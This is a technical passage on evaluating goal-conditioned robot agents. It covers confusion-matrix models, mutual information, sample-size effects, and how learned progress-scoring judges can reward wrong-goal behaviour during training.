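Differences in skill can distort the estimated bias here, as in other counts of completed goals. Suppose the agent completes goal j in a fraction c_j of the episodes where it tries for that goal. Among completed episodes, c_j multiplies b_j in every row of the matrix, so a difference in skill changes the estimated bias but not the estimated similarity. If the robot in the earlier example had dropped half of the peaches it went for and none of the apples, a true bias of 2.4 to 1 would look like 1.2 to 1. Assigning episodes by first contact would again help.

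Empty cells are more awkward, because they make some of the odds zero or infinite. The default agent in the corridor never reaches F, so its odds of going to D under the command F are 12 to 0. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to every count. For just the goals D and F, with "none" and N left out, this gives:

| Agent | Similarity of D and F | Bias toward D |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 25 to 1 |
| Weak | 0.11 | 1 to 1 |
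| Random | 1 | 1 to 1 |

The model separates all three agents, but the 25 should be read only as "very large". It comes from dividing 12.5 by 0.5, and with 120 episodes per command the same behaviour would give 241. The weak agent's 0.11 also comes from the added halves, since that agent never confuses the two goals.

A similarity of 1 means that changing the command from D to F doesn't affect which goal the agent reaches. D and F are 20 m apart in opposite directions, so the default agent presumably isn't confusing them. It ignores the command, and the model has no separate number for how much an agent does that. An evaluator can check for this by including goals that have little in common. Real confusion should mainly affect similar pairs, whereas an agent that ignores its commands will have a similarity close to 1 for every pair.

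### Tests of the model

The model always fits a matrix with two goals, because it has two adjustable numbers for two error rates. A good fit there is no evidence that the model is right. With three goals, the model makes a prediction that can fail. For any goals A, B and C,

P(B | A) · P(C | B) · P(A | C) = P(C | A) · P(B | C) · P(A | B).

Under the similarity choice model, multiplying the confusion rates around the three goals must give the same product in either direction, because both products contain the same biases and similarities. This property is called *quasi-symmetry*. De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, tested the model on ten published confusion matrices and concluded that it doesn't hold universally, because the data systematically violated quasi-symmetry.

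A violation can also be hard to detect. In Miller and Nicely's six-consonant test, the products for "pa", "ta" and "ka" differ by about a third, but by a rough calculation this difference could be due to chance, even with 996 responses to these three syllables. Few robot experiments have that many episodes for three goals.

A 1978 experiment by Kornbrot is more worrying because it concerns bias directly. Two people identified eight sounds by loudness, once under neutral conditions and once with payoffs that rewarded certain answers. The results departed significantly from the model, especially with the biased payoffs. In the model, such payoffs are supposed to change b_j but not the similarities. However, Kornbrot tested a special case that restricts the similarities, and the general model might have fitted better.

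Agents could easily break the assumption of symmetry. A robot that has never handled a peach may take the apple when asked for a peach, because an apple is the closest thing it knows, but never take a peach when asked for an apple. With only two goals, this would appear in the model as a bias toward apples. A robot with a general bias toward apples should also take them when asked for a lemon or a pan, so an evaluator should check the rows for those other goals before concluding that the apple is a default goal. The model is best used to summarize the matrix, not to explain how the agent chooses.

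### How much the outcome reveals about the command

An evaluator may first want to know whether the command affects the outcome at all. Suppose an observer sees only where an agent ended up and tries to guess the command. *Mutual information* measures how much the outcome reduces the observer's uncertainty, in bits. If p(i, j) is the share of all episodes with command i and outcome j, and p(i) and p(j) are the overall shares of that command and that outcome, then

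I = Σ p(i, j) · log₂ [ p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j)) ],

summed over all the cells with at least one episode. Unlike the choice model, this formula can include "none" as an outcome, and empty cells cause no trouble.

With three equally frequent commands, the largest possible value is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The default agent scores 0, because a stop at D says nothing about the command. The random agent also scores 0. When the weak agent reaches a goal, the observer knows the command for certain, which is worth 1.58 bits, and when it stops halfway, the outcome "none" is worth nothing. It reaches a goal in a third of its episodes, so it scores 0.53 bits. (This counts only the outcome in the matrix. An observer who saw the exact stopping points could also distinguish +5 m, +6 m and −5 m.)

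Miller and Nicely used the same measure on their confusion matrices because a plain accuracy score treats all errors as equivalent. In their main experiment, one person read out syllables with 16 different consonants and four others wrote down what they heard, guessing if necessary. The researchers added noise or filtered out some frequencies, and collected 4,000 responses for each condition. Three of the conditions had almost the same accuracy:

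| Condition | Correct consonant | Correct about voicing | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only low frequencies, 200–300 Hz | 26.5% | 93% | 1.16 bits |
| Loud noise, nearly full frequency range | 27.0% | 90% | 0.96 bits |
| Only high frequencies, 3,000–5,000 Hz | 27.2% | 63% | 0.62 bits |

Voicing is the vibration of the vocal cords that distinguishes "b" from "p", and guessing would get it right about half the time. When listeners heard only low frequencies, they usually got the voicing right and confused consonants within the voiced or voiceless group. Their errors were much more scattered when they heard only high frequencies. The information was nearly twice as high with low frequencies, although listeners identified slightly fewer consonants correctly.

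If an agent confused apples with peaches but never with pans, its outcome would also tell us something about the request, namely that the user asked for a fruit. An agent that pursues the same default goal whatever the user asks for reveals nothing about the request, however reliably it reaches that goal.

Miller and Nicely also calculated the information for each feature of the consonants separately, by grouping the sounds that share it. An evaluator could do this for the parts of a command. Suppose a robot receives four equally frequent commands, each pairing one of two cubes with one of two plates. It always picks up the right cube but always puts it on the yellow plate. The full matrix gives 1 bit out of a possible 2. Separate calculations give 1 bit for the cube and 0 for the plate, which shows that the plate named in the command has no effect. These figures add up to the total only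 if the parts of the command vary independently. Miller and Nicely's features overlapped, so with perfect hearing their separate figures would have added up to 4.89 bits, although 16 equally frequent consonants can carry only 4.

Mutual information can't identify a default goal or even show that one exists, since the default and random agents both score 0. It also doesn't measure whether the agent reaches the commanded goal. The earlier agent that swaps N and F scores the maximum of 1.58 bits if it always goes to D when commanded to, because an observer who knew about the swap could work out every command from the outcome. This agent succeeds in 12 of 36 episodes, the same success rate as the other three agents.

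### Mutual information as a measure of control

Some recent theoretical work uses mutual information to describe an agent's control over its environment. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, argue that a good goal-conditioned policy is one whose future behaviour depends strongly on the commanded goal. They relate the mutual information between goals and behaviour to *goal sensitivity*, the average gain in performance on a goal from commanding that goal instead of a random one.

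For the weak agent, the success rate on the commanded goal is 1/3. If we choose the command at random, it stops at any particular goal in only 1/9 of episodes. Its goal sensitivity is therefore 1/3 − 1/9, or 0.22. The results for all four agents are:

| Agent | Success rate | Goal sensitivity | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.33 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Random | 0.33 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Weak | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.53 bits |
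| Swaps N and F | 0.33 | 0 | 1.58 bits |

Goal sensitivity doesn't reward the agent that swaps its goals, because its perfect results on D only offset its errors on N and F. If an agent ends every episode at one of n equally frequent goals, goal sensitivity equals the success rate minus 1/n, so it only corrects the success rate for chance.

Modirshanechi and colleagues also define a *consistency condition*, which requires an agent to do at least as well on each goal when commanded to pursue it as when commanded to pursue another. The agent that swaps its goals fails because it reaches N only when commanded to reach F. The default agent passes because it reaches D equally often under every command, and the condition allows ties.

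For consistent agents, success rate and mutual information constrain each other. If an agent always ends at one of three goals, the bounds imply that a 90% success rate corresponds to between 1.02 and 1.38 bits of mutual information. At 60%, the range is 0.21 to 0.78 bits, so two agents with the same success rate can differ almost fourfold in mutual information. Mutual information is therefore most useful for agents that fail fairly often, because their patterns of errors can vary more.

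### Training on distant goals

A related theory helps explain why an agent might stop using its goal. The hindsight method described at the start treats a state the agent reached later in an episode as if it were the commanded goal. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) measures, as Lian and colleagues do, how much information the command and the agent's next action share once the current state is known. It proves that this information can't increase as the substitute goals are taken from further in the future, provided the behaviour in the training data depends only on the current state.

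A goal gives less information about the next action when different paths lead to the same result. For example, a robot can put three cubes in their final places in up to six different orders. A goal that shows only the finished arrangement may give little information about which cube to move now, while a goal a few steps away usually makes it clear.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a planner gave each policy a series of nearby goals at test time, so the policy never had to plan far ahead. Policies that learned by copying recorded actions still did much worse if their training goals had been distant. Policies trained with reinforcement learning were more robust, though how much more depended on the method. The researchers also measured how much a small change in the goal altered the action, compared with a small change in the state. Training on more distant goals made the policies less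 sensitive to the goal relative to the state, even when the goal was nearby.

This measurement covers only small changes in the goal, so it does not estimate mutual information, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. An agent could ignore a 1 cm shift in the goal and still respond correctly to a completely different goal. However, their intervention suggests that sensitivity matters. They trained a policy to imitate both the actions of a teacher trained on nearby goals and how those actions responded to the state. The policy's success at moving one cube with two others present rose from 18% to 74%, and its actions became more sensitive to the goal.

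Zhou and colleagues' analysis predicts that as the goal's influence on a policy declines, the policy will act more like the typical behavior in the training data for the current state. If that behavior usually leads to one place, the result would look like default-goal collapse. If it leads to many places, the agent would look more like the random agent.

### How many episodes are enough

A corridor agent that succeeds in 12 of 36 episodes has an observed success rate of 33%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 50%. (This is a Wilson interval, which Wilcox and colleagues also use for their 50 episodes per task.) Each cell of the matrix is less certain because it comes from only 12 episodes. For 4 out of 12, the interval is about 14% to 61%.

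A cell can be empty even if the agent sometimes makes that confusion. If an agent confuses two goals with probability q, the chance of seeing no confusions in 12 episodes is (1 − q)¹². This chance is 5% when q is about 22%, which is therefore the one-sided 95% upper limit for an empty cell. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 episodes of that command.

Estimates from the choice model are also imprecise. If the apple and peach results came from 20 episodes per command, the approximate 95% intervals would be 0.12 to 0.64 for the similarity and 1.04 to 1 through 5.8 to 1 for the bias toward the peach. With 100 episodes per command, the interval for the bias would narrow to between about 1.7 to 1 and 3.6 to 1, which would clearly show a preference for the peach but leave its strength uncertain.

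Mutual information has a different problem, because small samples make it too high on average. A random agent won't stop exactly 4 times at each goal under every command, and the formula treats any unevenness as information. Treves and Panzeri, in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculated the average size of this error for recordings from neurons, as a series in which the leading term shrinks in proportion to the number of samples. For r commands, c outcomes and N episodes, the usual approximation is

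(r − 1) · (c − 1) / (2N · ln 2).

With 3 commands, 4 outcomes and 36 episodes, this is 6/49.9, or about 0.12 bits. An agent that sometimes ended at each of the four outcomes, but whose outcomes did not depend on the command, would therefore score about 0.12 bits on average. The weak agent's 0.53 bits is well above that, but a score of 0.15 would be no reason to think an agent responds to commands.

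Large matrices need far more data. With 10 commands, 11 outcomes and 200 episodes, the expected error is about 0.32 bits. Miller and Nicely considered their 4,000 responses enough to ignore the error, which is reasonable for most of their conditions, where the information was 1 to 3.5 bits. But in the loudest noise they reported only 0.061 bits, and the formula gives an expected error of 0.041 bits, so about two thirds of the reported information may be error from the limited sample.

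Panzeri and Treves discuss corrections of this kind in more detail in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures* (1996). In *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures* (2007), Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues recommended a combination of corrections that works with as few trials per stimulus as there are possible responses. These methods are for sequences of nerve impulses and may not transfer directly to an agent with one outcome per episode. A simple alternative is to shuffle the commands among the recorded episodes many times, calculate the information each time, and compare the average with the original result. Shuffling breaks any real connection between command and outcome, so any remaining information is due to chance.

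All these calculations assume that episodes are independent. If a simulator and policy always behave identically from the same starting state, 12 episodes from that state amount to one observation. Evaluators should vary the starting positions and scenes instead of repeating them.

### When to pool cells

Combining rows or columns also helps with small counts. An evaluator who suspects that the apple is a default goal could combine all the commands for other objects into one row and count how many of those episodes end at the apple. Ten such commands with 12 episodes each would give 120 episodes. If none ended at the apple, the one-sided limit would fall from 22% to about 2.5%.

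Pooling can also hide whether errors come from a preference for one goal or from confusion between similar goals. Suppose 12 of those 120 episodes ended at the apple. If the errors are spread over all ten commands, they suggest a weak general preference for the apple. If all 12 came from the command to fetch a peach, they suggest that the robot confuses peaches with apples or doesn't know what a peach is. The pooled row would show 10% in both cases, so the evaluator should check the separate rows before combining them, even if each is too small to analyse alone.

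Combining similar goals is reasonable if the user doesn't care about the difference between them, but it counts confusions between them as successes. In Miller and Nicely's test with six consonants, listeners were right 44% of the time. If we count confusions between "p" and "k" and between "d" and "g" as correct, the figure rises to 68%. Grouping all the voiceless sounds together and all the voiced ones together raises it to 94%. The three figures together show that most errors stayed within a group, but the last figure alone would make the listeners look nearly perfect.

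The evaluator should group the goals, for example by category or colour, before seeing the results, and keep a suspected default goal in its own column. In the corridor, combining D and N would double the default agent's success rate, just as the 2 m tolerance did.

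## Learned progress scores that may ignore the command

A simulator can check whether the soup is in the basket because it stores the position of every object. A robot in a real kitchen has only its sensors, and nobody has programmed a success test for most of the tasks people might give it. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) explains that training robots by trial and error therefore usually depends on people who label each episode or on hand-written scoring rules that break easily. Many researchers now use a learned model instead, which takes the instruction and a video of the robot and estimates how much of the task is complete. We call such a model a *judge*.

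A judge usually outputs a number from 0 to 1, and it can give a new one at every moment of the video. The training labels are often based on when a frame appears in the video. For example, *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) takes 11 evenly spaced frames from each demonstration and labels them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. This requires no human labelling, but it can confuse elapsed time with real progress, as *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

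### Scores that rise over a demonstration

The usual check is whether a judge's scores rise over a successful demonstration. The *value-order correlation* (VOC) is the rank correlation between the order of the frames and their scores, so it is 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) reports an average VOC of 0.942 for its best judge on 497 successful episodes, and 0.858 for another judge, Robometer.

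They also warn that VOC doesn't test whether a judge uses the instruction. Every video in this check shows a success and comes with the right instruction, so a judge that rewards any competent-looking movement can pass.

Suppose a judge for the corridor test gives 1 to an agent that stops at any goal and 0.5 to one that stops halfway. The score rises steadily as the agent walks, so the judge's VOC on successful demonstrations is 1. The default and random agents would average 1.00, because they always stop at some goal. The weak agent, the only one that always heads for the commanded goal, would average 0.67.

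A judge with a higher VOC can even be worse at telling success from failure. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) marks only the first frame of each video with its position, because a judge given every frame's position can "cheat" by counting frames. Marking all the frames raised the rank correlation on demonstrations of new tasks from 0.79 to 0.85, but lowered the correlation for ranking failures, near-successes and successes from 0.82 to 0.71.

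### Training with mismatched instructions

ReWiND's training includes videos that don't match the instruction. If R is the judge's score, z is the instruction, o is a matching video with T frames and o′ is a video of something else, the loss is

Σ (R(o up to frame t, z) − t/T)² + Σ R(o′ up to frame t, z)²,

with both sums over t from 1 to T. The first sum teaches the judge to give a matching video a score that rises to 1. The second teaches it to give a mismatched video 0 throughout, however well the robot moves.

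The second sum penalizes a judge for ignoring the instruction. Suppose each video appears equally often with its own instruction and with a wrong one. A judge that ignores the instruction must give a frame the same score x in both cases, and the x that minimizes (x − t/T)² + x² is half of t/T. A judge that uses the instruction can reduce the loss to zero, so training favours it. But the first judge's scores would still rise from near 0 to 0.5 over each demonstration, so its VOC would be 1.

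How much the judge learns about the instruction depends on the mismatched videos. If they mostly come from other scenes, it can reject them because they show the wrong objects, without learning to distinguish two tasks in the same kitchen. Lee and colleagues address this by keeping the video fixed and replacing its instruction with a wrong or nearly correct one.

ReWiND also plays parts of videos backwards, so that a robot picking up a cup appears to drop it, and trains the scoring model to lower the score when this happens. This helps with clumsy failures, but not with a robot that smoothly completes the wrong task, because its video shows no reversal of progress.

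### Scoring every video under every instruction

*TOPReward* scores videos with a general-purpose vision-language model that needs no robot training. The model receives a video and a statement that the robot completes the instruction, and the score is the log probability the model assigns to the answer "True". Using the probability of the instruction's own words as the score worked less well, possibly because the model assigned a high probability to the word "apple" whenever an apple was in view, whether or not the robot had peeled it.

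To test whether the score depends on the instruction, Chen, Harrison and colleagues scored videos of 20 tasks, each under all 20 instructions. This gave a matrix with videos as rows and instructions as columns. They converted the scores to positive weights, then rescaled the matrix until each row and column summed to 1. The average weight on the diagonal measures how strongly the judge matches each video to its own instruction. If the judge's scores didn't depend on the instruction, this average would be 1/20, or 0.05.

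| Judge | Average weight on the diagonal |
|---|---|
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.420 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.376 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.149 |

In a separate test on 150 successful episodes, replacing the correct instruction with one from another task lowered TOPReward's average score from −1.68 to −5.04. This means the typical probability of "True" fell from about 19% to 0.6%.

This matrix tests the judge, not the agent, although it looks like a confusion matrix of commanded and reached goals. A strong diagonal means that the judge can match each video to the instruction it fits, but the agent under evaluation could still go to its default goal every time.

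The rescaling can also hide a problem that matters in training. Suppose a judge gives these scores to two corridor videos:

| Video | "Go to D" | "Go to F" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent walks to D | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Agent walks to F | 0.08 | 0.40 |

If we use these scores as weights, the diagonal after rescaling is 0.75, well above the 0.50 expected by chance. Yet under the command "Go to F", walking to D gets a higher original score than walking to F. Rescaling removes the judge's general preference for videos of D, but an agent in training would still receive the original scores. An evaluator should also check whether the right video has the highest unscaled score in each column.

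The diagonal also depends on how the researchers convert scores to weights. Squaring all four numbers above would raise the diagonal from 0.75 to 0.90 without changing which video scores higher. This makes it hard to compare judges with different kinds of output, such as TOPReward and Robometer. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on their own videos, rescaling only the columns. Robometer had the strongest diagonal of the judges they compared.

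### Videos cut short and altered instructions

*ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 15 examples in which the video and instruction no longer matched. The paper's own system uses general-purpose models to identify the robot's current step and check when it is finished, while an unchanged copy of Robometer scores progress within the step. Errors are average distances from the correct score, on a 0–100 scale.

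The first test uses video that is cut short, so the score should reflect only the steps completed so far. TOPReward's error was 50.3, Robometer's was 32.7 and ProgressCompass's was 7.3.

The second test removed steps from the instruction, so the robot did more than it was asked and the score should end at 100. ProgressCompass had an error of 15.8, and the other judges had errors from 24.0 to 40.2. This test treats extra work as harmless, so a judge that passed it could give full marks to a robot that was asked for only an apple and added a banana.

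The third test used an instruction from an unrelated domain, so the correct score was 0 throughout. ProgressCompass's score never went above 0. The error was 25.4 for ProgressLM, 32.5 for TOPReward and 49.1 for Robo-Dopamine. VLAC, another judge, also had an error of 0.0, but its score ended at −63.8 even with the correct instruction, so it wasn't detecting the mismatch.

The setup explains some of these errors. For TOPReward, the researchers rescaled the scores within each video so that the highest became 100, so even a video with low raw scores throughout would reach 100 at some point. Chen, Harrison and colleagues intended this rescaling only for comparing moments within one video. Robo-Dopamine needs a picture of the goal, and the researchers gave it the last frame of the video being scored, so every video ended at its supposed goal.

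An instruction from another domain is also the easiest kind of mismatch to notice. An agent with a default goal usually does something plausible in the scene, such as taking the ketchup when told to take the soup. A judge could reject every unrelated instruction and still give that agent a full score, so plausible but wrong behavior needs a separate test.

### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Robometer's scores on a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The robot sometimes failed by opening the upper drawer instead. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85.0% of the time, but only 53.9% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer (chance is 50%). When they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes that opened the middle one.

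The overall figure looks good because only about 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer. If a judge couldn't tell the drawers apart at all but recognized every other failure, it would score 0.17 × 50% + 0.83 × 100%, or about 91%.

Training a judge on nearly correct instructions doesn't necessarily solve this problem. RoboReward-8B, which Lee and colleagues trained this way, gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95. They found that judges with smaller average errors led to better robot training on three simulated tasks, but a small average error doesn't rule out this problem either.

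### Using the score as a reward

If a judge gives credit for the wrong goal, training on its scores could reinforce that goal. Liang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a physical robot with each of two judges. Its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer but only to 55% with RoboReward, which often gave the maximum reward for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object.

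Luo and colleagues measured the effect directly, and found it with Robometer as well. They trained the drawer robot with different rewards and tested it in 512 simulated episodes per training run. The table adds the average changes they report to the starting rates:

| Reward | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |
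| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |

Success rose with either judge, so someone watching only the success rate would think training was working. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised success from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

Training on Robometer's scores can make wrong-drawer failures more common even if it scores successes higher, because most failures accomplish very little and score low. A standard model of this kind of training multiplies each episode's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the episode's reward and β controls how far the robot may move from its original behaviour, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Under light training, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. Robometer's average was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall,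 so both outcomes should replace the low-scoring failures.

A second task, stacking a red cube on a block, shows that the result can depend on the layout. The robot initially chose between two cubes by position, and Robometer gave higher scores for stacking the cube from the second position. When a similar cube was in that position, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the red cube was in that position, the rate fell from 18% to 0%. If only this last layout had been tested, the robot would have seemed to have learned to follow the instruction.

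These experiments show that a learned reward can make a wrong goal more common. Each task had a single command, so they don't show an agent going to one default under many commands, but the same model can illustrate how that might happen. Suppose an agent commanded to reach F goes to D in 60% of episodes, to F in 10% and to neither in 30%. If the judge gives D and F the same high score, training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays at six to one. Once the other failures are gone, the agent goes to D in 86% of episodes and to F in 14%, so its default share and its success rate have both risen.

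Choosing between trained agents by their scores carries a similar risk, although this is also an inference. The corridor judge that rewards any completed walk would score the default or random agent above the weak one.

Luo and colleagues propose a check to perform before training. Researchers run the untrained robot, label its wrong-object episodes and see whether these score higher than the episodes they could replace. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, although in two they applied it only after training.

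They also corrected the reward in simulation. After each episode, they moved the objects that the instruction didn't name back to their original positions, rendered the images again and gave those to Robometer. With this correction, wrong-drawer failures earned an average reward of 0.19 before training, below the overall average of 0.27. After training, these failures made up 16.0% of episodes, close to the result with the simulator's own measure. The policies trained with the corrected reward also opened the wrong drawer less often on the physical robot.

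A better reward may not be enough for an agent with a strong default behaviour. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that ReWiND didn't help a robot that confidently performed the wrong task. They attribute this to bad behaviour being slow to unlearn and to a training method that kept the robot close to what it already did.
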